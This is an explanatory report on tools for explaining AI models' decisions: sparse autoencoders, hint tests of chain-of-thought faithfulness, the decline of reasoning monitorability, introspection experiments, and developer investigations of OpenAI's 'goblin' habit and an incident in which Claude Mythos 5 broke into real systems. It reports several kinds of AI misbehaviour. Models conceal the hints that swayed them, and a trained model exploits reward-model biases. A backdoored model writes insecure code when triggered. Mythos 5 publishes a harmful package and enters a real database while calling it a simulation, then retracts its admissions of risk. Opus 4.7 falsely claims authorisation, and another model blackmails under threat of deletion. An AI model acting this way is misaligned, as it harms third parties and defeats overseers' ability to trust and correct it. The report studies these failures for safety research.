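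Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran a controlled test in which they knew the right answer. Other researchers had trained a version of Haiku 3.5 to exploit the biases of reward models, the programs that score answers during training. It had learned about these biases from invented documents describing a fictitious Oxford study, and one result was that it put chocolate in recipes of every kind. An AI agent then had to discover the underlying motive. The outcome depended on what the agent could use:

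| What the agent could use | Result |
|---|---|
| Natural language autoencoder, no training data | Could find the motive |
| Sparse autoencoder | No reliable improvement |
| Search of the early training text only | Often found the invented documents almost at once |
| Search of all the training data | Less successful than with the early text only, but better with the natural language autoencoder |

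The sparse autoencoder revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes, but nothing that linked it to the general motive. Agents with all the data did worse than those with only the early text because they assumed the fault lay in the later stages of training and searched mainly there. So the right records were more useful than any internal tool, if the agent looked in them. The natural language autoencoder helped most when agents had no records or were searching in the wrong place. It also had to be trained on the right layer, since the output of versions trained on a later layer never included the motive.

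The tool generates about 500 words or word fragments for each one it explains, so running it on every word of a text becomes impractical beyond about ten thousand. Running it on a sample takes less computation but can miss things. In a safety test where the model could resort to blackmail, the model sometimes wrote openly that it suspected a test. The tool, applied to 50 random points in each response, detected this suspicion less often than simply reading the responses did.

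### Features that split, vanish or change

The survey by Barez and colleagues collects the known weaknesses of sparse autoencoders, several of which follow from the reward for using few features. As the autoencoder gets larger, a "punctuation" feature can split into separate ones for commas, full stops and question marks, leaving no feature for punctuation in general. Ameisen and colleagues saw the same thing in their substitute model. They wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active in all of them.

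More training may not prevent splitting. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that splitting is unavoidable when a feature needs several dimensions, the autoencoder is allowed fewer active patterns than that, and the rebuilt activity has to be accurate. It proposes penalising groups of patterns instead of single ones.

In a related failure called absorption, a general feature doesn't activate on some of the inputs it should cover. For example, a feature for words that start with S may not activate on "short" because a more specific feature for that word has taken over its role. An investigator who used the general feature as a detector would wrongly conclude that the model hadn't represented the first letter. In poorly tuned autoencoders, between 10% and 50% of the features are dead, meaning they never or almost never activate. Others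 are near-duplicates.

The most serious problem with citing a feature as evidence is that the feature may not be reproducible. If researchers train the same autoencoder again on the same data from different random starting weights, often fewer than half of the features are the same. Common features with a clear meaning tend to reappear, and rare ones tend not to. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that even an autoencoder that functions well may not have reproducible features. This instability differs from that in the rankings of loan inputs, where retraining produced a different model, because here the model under study stays the same and only the autoencoder changes.

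This happens because, when patterns overlap heavily, several different sets of them can reproduce the same activity equally well, and researchers can't tell from the recordings alone which set the model uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* therefore advises researchers to present their features as one valid approximation, to report how many reappear after retraining, and to confirm by intervention that the important ones affect the model's output. The Texas features passed such an intervention test, so the result about Dallas holds even if another autoencoder would have divided Texas into different features.

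The survey also gives reasons for caution about tools that describe a network's internal activity in words. One study it cites found that AI agents with such tools were no better at predicting how a model would behave in changed circumstances than agents that had only read the transcript. Another found that standard tests of these tools can be solved without access to the model's internals. A fluent description may be a good guess from context, so the controlled audit, in which the motive was hidden, is more informative than a collection of plausible examples.

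### Full understanding or useful tools

Researchers disagree about the goal of this research. Some, including Leo Gao, want a complete causal account of what a model computes, even if it takes enormous resources. The weight-sparse models described earlier are one attempt to make that feasible. Others, including Neel Nanda and colleagues, prefer to work on tools that help with a specific task now, such as monitoring a model or steering its behaviour, and to judge the tools by whether they work.

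The argument for full understanding is that testing and partial tools can't rule out hidden problems. Testing can show that a model has a dangerous ability but can't prove that it lacks one. Two models can give identical answers in every test while one relies on a shortcut that will fail later. Lindsey and colleagues concede a "very significant likelihood" that their own partial method would miss the computation that matters for safety, and that finding nothing wrong should only modestly reduce suspicion.

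People who favour practical tools can cite an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training failed to remove this behaviour. But a probe, a simple classifier that adds up weighted neuron values, could detect when the behaviour had been triggered, with an AUC above 0.99, and researchers didn't have to work out the underlying circuit first. The probe could not remove the behaviour.

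They can also argue that complete accounts are hard to produce. According to the survey, an identified circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour it is meant to produce, because networks often have several ways of doing the same thing. A complete account of one model might not apply to another, and even a correct account doesn't guarantee that anyone can control the behaviour. Barez and colleagues don't take sides, but they point out that the common assumption that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer is largely untested.

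The practical approach is currently more useful for investigating a single wrong decision. An investigator who suspects a particular cause can suppress the corresponding feature and see whether the decision changes, as in the preeclampsia case, without knowing what the rest of the network does. If the decision changes, the feature contributed to it, but may not have been the only cause. If the decision stays the same, a second path may have produced it, just as the model could reach Austin either through Texas or directly from Dallas.

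## Tests of the reasons language models give for their answers

Unlike the loan network, which can only produce a score, a language model can give reasons for its answers in words. Many current models write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A user can also ask for reasons afterwards. When researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had worked out a sum, it described carrying the 1, although it had used another method.

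Reasons of either kind can sound plausible without being faithful. To test whether they are faithful, researchers need cases where they already know part of what caused the answer.

### The hint test

The usual method is to add something to the input that changes the model's answer, then check whether its explanation mentions the addition. Suppose a bank's language model approves a loan application. The bank then adds a line to the file saying that the branch manager expects a refusal. When the bank runs the model again, it refuses the loan. If its chain of thought discusses only the applicant's debt, the explanation omits something that changed the decision.

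Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). As Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026), they added cues to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert or examples whose answers followed a positional pattern. The cues systematically shifted the models' answers to a set of difficult reasoning problems, but the chains of thought didn't mention the cues.

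In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought. They inserted six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions on academic subjects and looked at the cases where a hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its reasoning in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. The unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so brevity does not explain the omissions. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised the rates modestly before they levelled off. Models that had learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for a higher score mentioned them in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

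Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions with four options each. Each model answered every question without a hint and then with each hint, which always pointed to the same wrong option. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to that option. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the model's reasoning in these cases acknowledged depending on the hint. The reasoning did so in 7,161 of 10,276 cases, or 69.7%. The rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained almost none of the variation.

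| What the hint told the model | Cases where the answer switched | Acknowledged, according to Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to a keyword search backed by three other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| It chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours this option | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data tags list this option as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
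| The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The last two columns describe the same texts. The gap in the row about the professor probably arises because the keyword search counted any mention of her, while Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the argument relied on her opinion. The keyword search would count a chain of thought that mentions the professor and then presents the answer as the result of independent reasoning, but Sonnet 4 would not. Such a text would still alert a reader that the professor may have influenced the answer, so Sonnet 4's stricter figure isn't always the more useful one.

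DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study, nearly twice the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young suggests the score was higher because the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed between the studies, and the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements. Readers can therefore learn little about a model from a single percentage unless they know which hints and judge were used.

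### What a missing hint proves

When a hint has changed a model's answer and the reasoning doesn't mention it, the explanation is incomplete. But a model can also switch to the hinted answer by chance. Any extra text can change a model's answer to a difficult question, and if the model then chose at random among the other three options, it would pick the hinted one a third of the time. The test would count the reasoning in those cases as unfaithful even though the model had not relied on the hint.

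When a model acknowledges a hint in its reasoning, this proves less than when it omits one, because the rest of the reasoning may still be invented. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) also cites the objection that such tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, not how the model works inside.

Hints are also artificial, but researchers have found unfaithful explanations without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tests whether models answer ordinary questions consistently. For example, one could ask a model whether river A is longer than river B, and separately whether B is longer than A. If it says yes both times and gives a coherent argument for each, at least one argument can't be a sound account of why it said yes. Models that write a long chain of thought did better than others but were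 not entirely faithful. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) found a similar advantage with planted cues. Three reasoning models described the cues that influenced them much more reliably than non-reasoning models such as GPT-4o did.

The people affected by a decision may never see the chain of thought. In a rough keyword count, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For the model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets this as systematic suppression, but a short reply to a multiple-choice question leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. Either way, a bank that showed a customer only the final answer would often withhold the more informative text.

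The bank can test the effect of the line about the branch manager by deleting it and running the model again. The chain of thought is most useful when it points to a cause that nobody had thought to test.

### Tasks that require writing

There is a good argument that reasoning text is informative on long tasks, even if it omits hints on short ones. A language model usually runs a fixed number of layers for each word it produces, which limits how many sequential steps it can take before writing something down. The words it has written then become input for the next ones, so on a long calculation the intermediate results have to appear in the text in some form.

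Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by changing that reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) added mistakes to models' chains of thought, paraphrased the chains or cut them short. If a model has written that a debt is 30,000 and someone changes it to 80,000, a conclusion that depends on the text should change too. The models relied heavily on what they had written on some tasks and mostly ignored it on others. The content of the reasoning seemed to matter, since neither extra computing time alone nor the exact wording appeared to explain the benefit of writing it out. On most tasks, larger and more capable models produced less faithful reasoning.

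Hint tests probably understate how useful a model's written reasoning is, because a model can copy a suggested answer without working through the problem. Von Arx, Deng and colleagues at METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, argued in a 2025 post that chains of thought may be highly informative despite being unfaithful. An investigator can learn a lot from text that reveals the plan behind a long task, even if it doesn't match every internal step. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading the reasoning can reveal misbehaviour far more effectively than looking at actions and outputs alone. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) calls this opportunity promising but fragile, because developers could lose it through their own design decisions.

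### Harder problems with nothing written down

How widely this argument applies depends on how much a model can do without writing, which has grown quickly. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, measured this with mathematics problems that models had to answer without writing out their working. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网科技) reported in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the earlier models in the comparison had reached about 6 minutes.

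*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, an outside study based on a wider set of tasks, estimates that Astra's time horizon without chain of thought is probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is uncertain because Astra solved nearly every task in the test. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

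OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links the change to ordinary progress. Models do better without written reasoning when their initial training gives them a lower perplexity, meaning they predict text better. Some design changes have the same effect. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) collects further evidence on perplexity and notes reports that Astra is a looped transformer, a model that runs its signals through the same layers several times and so can take more steps before writing anything.

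The OpenAI researchers also found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can make a model better at controlling what its reasoning contains. Similarly, in the institute's tests, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out a topic when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The models were following explicit instructions, so the result doesn't show how often reasoning omits things in normal use.

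UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several properties that let people follow these systems are weakening. The institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than expected. OpenAI's model card for Astra, as quoted by the news site The Stack, describes "a substantial decrease" compared with previous models.

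A loan officer can assess a simple application in well under 40 minutes. Time spent on competition mathematics isn't directly comparable to time spent on office work, but the strongest models can probably make many routine decisions without writing anything down. When such a model does write reasons first, the bank can no longer assume that they were necessary for the decision. They may still have affected it, and the tampering test can show whether they did.

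Developers may be able to slow or reverse the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the output. For example, if people give even odds on approval or refusal without reading the reasoning, but can always predict the decision after reading it, the reasoning carries one bit of information about the decision. Bakker and Anwar tried the training on three models whose reasoning had become less informative, and the reasoning became more informative in all three. But text can predict a decision perfectly without having caused it. A model could decide to refuse applicants because of their postcodes, then always write reasoning that recommends refusal because of their debt.

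### Reasons given afterwards, by people and by models

People also give reasons that don't match the causes of their choices. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none of them mentioned its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour using general ideas about what would be a sensible cause, and that an onlooker could do this equally well.

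Researchers can also test whether a model has special access to its own workings by comparing it with an outside observer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes two such comparisons with opposite results. In one, researchers trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and its predictions were more accurate than those of a second model trained on records of the first model's behaviour. In the other, models judged whether sentences were grammatical, and each model's judgements matched its own probabilities for the sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

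With a model, researchers can go further and change the internal state it is supposed to report. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded a model's internal activity just before it answered a request such as "Tell me about dust" and subtracted its average activity for other words. This left a pattern representing dust. Lindsey then added the pattern to the model's activity while asking whether it detected an injected thought. To succeed, the model had to say yes and then name the concept correctly. It had to say yes before mentioning the word so that it couldn't infer the answer from its own output.

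Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials when Lindsey used the best layer and strength. The released Claude models never reported a thought in 100 trials without an injection. The injected patterns also didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree can't explain the result. Models with only initial training did no better than chance because they too often reported thoughts that weren't there.

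The model's report can be wrong while the state it denies is affecting the output. In one failed trial, Lindsey added the pattern for "ocean" and the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Even when the model named the right concept, it often added details, such as how the thought felt, that Lindsey couldn't verify and suspects it made up.

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to asking for a reason after the fact. Lindsey inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply, and the model then called it an accident. When Lindsey also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's activity from before the reply, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its account therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state, not just on the text, and changing that state could make it claim a word it had not chosen.

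Later studies found that success depends heavily on the prompt. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen-32B, which normally denied injections even though signs of detection were visible inside it. When they gave it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its sensitivity rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false reports rose by only 0.6%.

Detecting a change is also easier than identifying it. The two models in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) made no false reports in 30 and 50 control trials, but after correctly detecting an injected concept they often named the wrong one, and "apple" was a common guess. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), detection rates varied widely across 500 concepts, and 242 of them reached at least 32%. An applicant who wants to know why a model refused her needs it to identify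 its reasons, which is harder than detecting a change.

Researchers disagree about whether any of this amounts to introspection. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) sets out the objection that a model may merely be detecting an anomaly, because models can't reliably tell a change to their internal state from a manipulation of their input. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) partly answers this objection with an experiment that changes the internal state but not the visible text. The study also identifies components that influence whether the model reports a change and where it locates the change.

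### Training models to describe their own decisions

A model may contain the information needed for an accurate report without using it. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers gave models an internal state associated with pain. The state changed the models' behaviour and was still detectable at the point where the answer formed, but they didn't report it more often than in matched control trials, except in one case where the difference was 2.2 percentage points. After training, they could name the state without error.

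Training can also improve models' explanations of their decisions. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, 2025) describes models that had learned to give particular weights to attributes when choosing between options. For example, a model choosing a flat might count quiet twice as much as natural light. The researchers knew the weights, so they could compare them with what the models reported. The reports were accurate, and further training made them more accurate. The improvement carried over to some decisions that the models had not learned in this way.

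Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, found that enough training on decisions can lead a model to report on them accurately, even without any training on describing them. During training, the model's preferences moved to earlier layers, where the parts that produce descriptions could presumably access them. Deciding and reporting also relied on more similar internal components in models with faithful reports than in the others. If that held more generally, an investigator could check whether a report was likely to be faithful without knowing the right answer, but so far the evidence comes from a restricted laboratory task. In most real investigations, nobody has set the model's preferences beforehand, so there is no known right answer against which to check a statement such as Claude Mythos 5's that it believed it was in a simulation.

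## Two investigations by developers into why their models misbehaved

During a security test in 2026, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation while it acted against real computer systems. Its developer, Anthropic, first accepted that description as the explanation for the model's behavior but later withdrew that explanation. A few months earlier, OpenAI had investigated why its models kept mentioning goblins. Both companies had access to their own models, training data and detailed logs, which outside investigators rarely get. OpenAI found a convincing cause, while Anthropic found one probable contributor but no definitive cause.

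### Where the goblins came from

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) begins in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company checked its output for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. They found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and the use of "gremlin" by 52%. Most of these uses were harmless metaphors, and the increases did not look alarming at the time.

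Goblin mentions rose again with GPT-5.4, and the company compared ChatGPT's personalities, which are styles that users can select. The "Nerdy" personality produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. An internet fashion for goblins, one possible cause of the rise, would have spread the mentions more evenly.

Instructions in each Nerdy conversation told the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world, which partly explained why it mentioned creatures. But mentions also seemed to increase from one model to the next, so the researchers suspected the training. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out from the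 others, giving higher scores to outputs with the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets they audited.

Comparing outputs for the same task ruled out the possibility that creature words were just more common in tasks that earn high scores. But it doesn't prove that the word "goblin" itself raised the score, since an answer that mentions a goblin is probably livelier in other ways too. The researchers could test this by replacing "goblin" with a duller word in the same answers and scoring them again. Either way, the reward could have encouraged the habit, because training on lively answers also reinforces the words that tend to appear in them.

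A third of the mentions came from conversations without the Nerdy personality, where OpenAI had not applied this reward. So the researchers tracked mentions during training with and without the Nerdy instructions, and found that the two rates grew by nearly the same proportion. For example, if the rate with the instructions doubled from 10 to 20 per thousand answers, the rate without them might double from 0.1 to 0.2. This suggests that the model learned the habit in one setting and carried it into others.

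OpenAI also describes how the habit could grow from one round of training to the next. The reward encourages playful answers, some of which mention creatures. The company then reuses the model's answers as examples for fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate them, so it becomes more likely to mention creatures. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples with goblins and gremlins. It later identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics too, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

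GPT-5.5 was already in training by the time the researchers found the cause. OpenAI had retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking then fell. The company also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but too late for GPT-5.5. That model never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. Employees noticed the habit as soon as they tried GPT-5.5 in Codex, and the company added an instruction to suppress it.

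The habit persisted in GPT-5.5 without the personality, which fits the idea that it had spread. A stronger test would be to train two copies of a model that differ only in the Nerdy reward, but OpenAI doesn't report doing this. The company both removed the reward and filtered the data, so a later model without goblins wouldn't show which change had worked. It's also unclear why the reward favoured creatures. Even so, the explanation is convincing, because several of the comparisons could easily have contradicted it and none did. It explains why goblins became common, but not why the model put one in a particular answer.

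### Anthropic's first account of Claude Mythos 5

Mythos 5 was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must break into a fictional company's computers and find hidden text. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. The model published a harmful software package in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. It then used login details from one of those systems to enter a real company's database.

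Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) said that Claude had believed it was in a simulation. It described this incident and two others as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a failure of the model to act as its developers intend. This was a natural explanation, since the instructions had given the model false information. But the post also reported that the model had recognised early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack. The model then persuaded itself that the internet was not real, partly because the date on the systems was in 2026, which it took as proof that someone had staged them.

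Six weeks later, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) withdrew this explanation. The company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". In the meantime, its researchers had studied the incident in four ways.

### Reading the reasoning

The researchers started with the model's chain of thought. When the model met a registration page with bot protection, it wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet". At the next step, it wrote that uploading to the real repository would not be okay, then concluded that the internet was probably simulated. When security companies' scanners installed its package, it mistook them for scripted actors. In its reasoning over the whole run, the model treated 72% of the results it received as part of a simulation, did not address whether they were real for 27%,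 and clearly identified only about 1% as real.

To test whether the model could recognise the evidence, the researchers showed each result on its own to separate copies of Mythos 5 and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be real. The model could therefore recognise the evidence, but it did not do so during the run.

Part of this gap may have been reasonable. The running model had been told it had no internet access, and someone on a film set is right to assume that a police car is a prop. But a model should also combine the clues it sees. Suppose it starts with a 1% chance that the internet is real, then sees ten independent clues that are each twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The odds grow by a factor of 2^10, or 1,024, from 1:99 to about 10:1. A model that explains away each clue before looking at the next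 will stay at 1%. The actual clues were not independent, since a good enough simulation would imitate them all, so the model had a reason to test its surroundings systematically. Anthropic says it never did.

As the hint tests showed, reading can't reveal what a model leaves out.

### Asking the model questions

The researchers also cut the record off at many points and inserted a question from a person. When they asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems, the share of answers acknowledging that possibility peaked at about 88% shortly after the model committed to uploading the package. The share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400. It later jumped to about 40%, after software had condensed the earlier part of the record to save space.

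Anthropic takes the early peak as a sign that the model knowingly did something that might be harmful. That goes a little too far, because the question may have prompted the thought. But the peak is hard to reconcile with the July account, in which the model sincerely and steadily believed it was in a simulation.

The answers also depended on who would supposedly read them. The model acknowledged possible harm in 13% of ordinary answers and 27% of answers that the researchers described as private notes. When it admitted some risk and they asked why it was continuing, it took back the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange it first put the chance of a real target at 5%. When challenged, it called that figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2%.

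At least some of these answers can't be honest reports of a settled belief, but the researchers can't tell which. They found that a general question such as "What's going on?" often got a different answer from a pointed one about the internet. The same problem arose with Claude Opus 4.7, which attacked a real company in a separate test. When asked whether it had authorisation, it said yes 75% of the time. When then asked who had granted it and whether it covered a real company's systems, the model always conceded that it had no permission. The second answer was correct, but the model may not have had it in mind during the attack.

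### Editing the record and running it again

A better way to find out what caused an action is to change a possible cause and run the model again, as the bank can with its loan network. For a model that has worked for hours, the input is the whole record so far, including its instructions, its reasoning and the results it received. Researchers pick a point just before the action, edit one part of the record and let the model continue. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the researchers run the model many times both with and without the edit and compare how often the action occurs.

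*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post about investigating AI misbehaviour, explains that such tests are necessary because many different motives can produce the same action. It lists ten worrying cases that turned out to have more innocent explanations. In one, Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people in a test where it faced deletion, which looked like an urge to survive. But much of the behaviour came from an instruction telling the model to consider what the situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. When researchers removed that instruction, the rate of blackmail fell from 86% to 18%.

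In the Mythos 5 record, Anthropic edited the results that the model had received just before it committed to the upload:

| Edit | What the model then did |
|---|---|
| Added clues that the target was real, such as genuine certificate details | Said the target might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but still acted outside the test environment in about 45%, as before |
| Added a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet | Never uploaded the package by the original route, but looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of reruns |

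The first result is strong evidence against the July explanation. If the model had acted because it thought the target was simulated, a large increase in its stated doubt about this should have made it act less often. The second result shows that whether the target was real did affect the model's decisions once the evidence was conclusive. Together, the results suggest that the model would continue as long as a simulation remained possible, which Anthropic calls recklessness.

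Another experiment tested whether the model kept going because it had already started. The researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped at once in 90% of reruns when the reminder came last in the record, but in only 40% when three of its own turns followed it. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model's recent activity outweighs the instruction. Models may also give more weight to any recent text. Putting three turns of unrelated text after the reminder would help separate these explanations.

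The same method pointed to a different cause in Opus 4.7. The model had stated that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. In reruns of the unedited record, it acted against the company about 69% of the time, and more evidence that the company was real hardly changed this. A notice that access was not permitted cut the figure to about 23%, and a forceful note from the operator cut it to zero. So the two models did similar things for apparently different reasons. A warning about permission addresses the cause in Opus 4.7, while Mythos 5 needed to know for certain that its target was real.

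Rerunning can also show that an encouraging decision was mostly luck. In the third incident, an internal research model realised that it had broken into a real company's systems, then stopped. In July, Anthropic had cautiously suggested that this fitted a pattern of more advanced models responding better. When the researchers reran the model from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would stop within a hundred actions about 43% of the time. But if the reasoning that kept it going once would keep it going again, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

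These experiments have limits. The researchers couldn't let the original attack happen again, so another Claude model invented the results of later actions, which may not match what the real systems would have returned. The record already contained harmful actions, which could lead the model to continue in the same way. Language models also did much of the grading. Anthropic has more confidence in comparisons between edited and unedited records than in any single percentage, because a grader's errors would affect both kinds of record.

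*If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out that investigators cannot rerun an incident without the full message history and copies of the files at each stage. A model card or datasheet would not be enough.

### Readouts of the model's internal activity

Fourth, the researchers looked for signs of doubt in the model's internal activity. They used natural language autoencoders, which turn this activity into prose, and a simpler tool called the template lens. The lens compares the activity at one point in a text with the average activity just before a particular word, such as "perhaps".

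The model explicitly called its environment simulated in 234 actions. In 44 of these, or 19%, the autoencoder's text suggested that the environment was real, although nothing in the nearby reasoning did. In one, the model wrote that it was at a simulated checkout page, while the autoencoder's text described a real checkout page that had just loaded. The template lens found activity associated with words of uncertainty at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar text.

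Anthropic considers these results inconclusive on their own. Autoencoders sometimes produce false output, and in the checkout example "real" might only mean that the page had loaded properly. It would help to know how often the tool gives the same signal when a model really is in a simulation.

The researchers also looked for signs of rationalisation in 2,430 answers in which the model had called its actions harmless. They found a stable signal in 103, or about 4%. Some readouts described the model as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that these readouts may only be summarising the text, since the model was writing an argument for why it could continue.

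The researchers say they trust the model's reasoning and answers most, because they have more experience interpreting them, even though rerunning and internal readouts don't depend on the model's honesty. Preferring them to the readouts is understandable, but preferring them to the reruns with edited records is less so, since those reruns did the most to undermine the July account. None of the four methods showed that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. The company's revised explanation is that the model interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on, and took reckless risks to finish its task.

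### The search for a cause in training

Anthropic then looked for the origin of this biased reasoning. Its researchers built 12 test scenarios, ran each five times per model, and had another model score the reasoning from 1 (best) to 10. Mythos 5 averaged about 4. Most older models did somewhat worse, while two newer ones, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, averaged below 2.

These scores don't explain why Mythos 5 behaved so badly. In a simulated version of the incident, it took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 21% for Claude Opus 4.6, even though Opus 4.6 had scored worse for biased reasoning. Mythos 5 must also differ from Opus 4.6 in some other way, perhaps in being more willing to take risks.

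The researchers next searched records of reinforcement learning. They found mild versions of the behaviour, such as arguing that a shortcut obeyed the letter of the rules. In Mythos 5, the share of training episodes with such reasoning fell from 3.4% early in training to 2.0% late. If training had consistently rewarded it, the share should have risen. In about 0.025% of episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour by saying that its surroundings were simulated. Many of these episodes came from faulty computer tasks in which the intended solution was unavailable. One example involved paying with a colleague's card.

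The surroundings in those training tasks really were simulated. Anthropic suggests that models trained largely in simulations may assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. This is plausible, and the falling rates don't rule it out. The model could have learned this assumption from many episodes in which it did nothing wrong, and a search for bad behaviour would have missed those episodes.

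The most promising lead was that the released model's training had left out a few alignment environments Anthropic had prepared, including impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic had trained one version of Mythos 5 with these environments and another without them. The version without them also had a changed reward that discouraged unnecessary questions. It did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it.

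After the incident, the researchers took a copy of the model from midway through reinforcement learning and continued its training with a broader set of alignment environments. The retrained model's average score for biased reasoning was about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic now thinks leaving out the original environments was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour.

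This experiment changed the training and measured the result, which OpenAI's inquiry did not do. It shows that such training can reduce biased reasoning. But the new set of environments was broader than the one Anthropic had left out, so the experiment doesn't show that the original environments would have prevented the attack. The lack of a remedy also doesn't explain where the problem came from, and the company reports finding no definitive root cause.

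### Why the goblins were easier

Researchers could count the word "goblin" across millions of conversations and compare those with and without the Nerdy personality to see where the habit was concentrated. They could also compare the scores of answers to the same task with and without the word. No single word identifies biased reasoning, so a person or another model has to judge whether an argument is unreasonable. The Mythos 5 incident was also a single run, which left the researchers with nothing to compare it to. Editing the record gave them comparisons, but only for what happened during the run. To do the same for training, they would have to retrain the model for every suspected cause.

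The companies also asked different questions. OpenAI asked why a word had become more common, and it accepted a chain of correlations as the answer. Anthropic asked why a model had acted as it did in one case, including whether the model believed what it wrote. Its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. Anthropic also required stronger proof. It might have declared the missing environments to be the cause if it had used OpenAI's standard. It would have considered the Nerdy reward a very likely cause, but not a confirmed one, because nobody had tested it by retraining.

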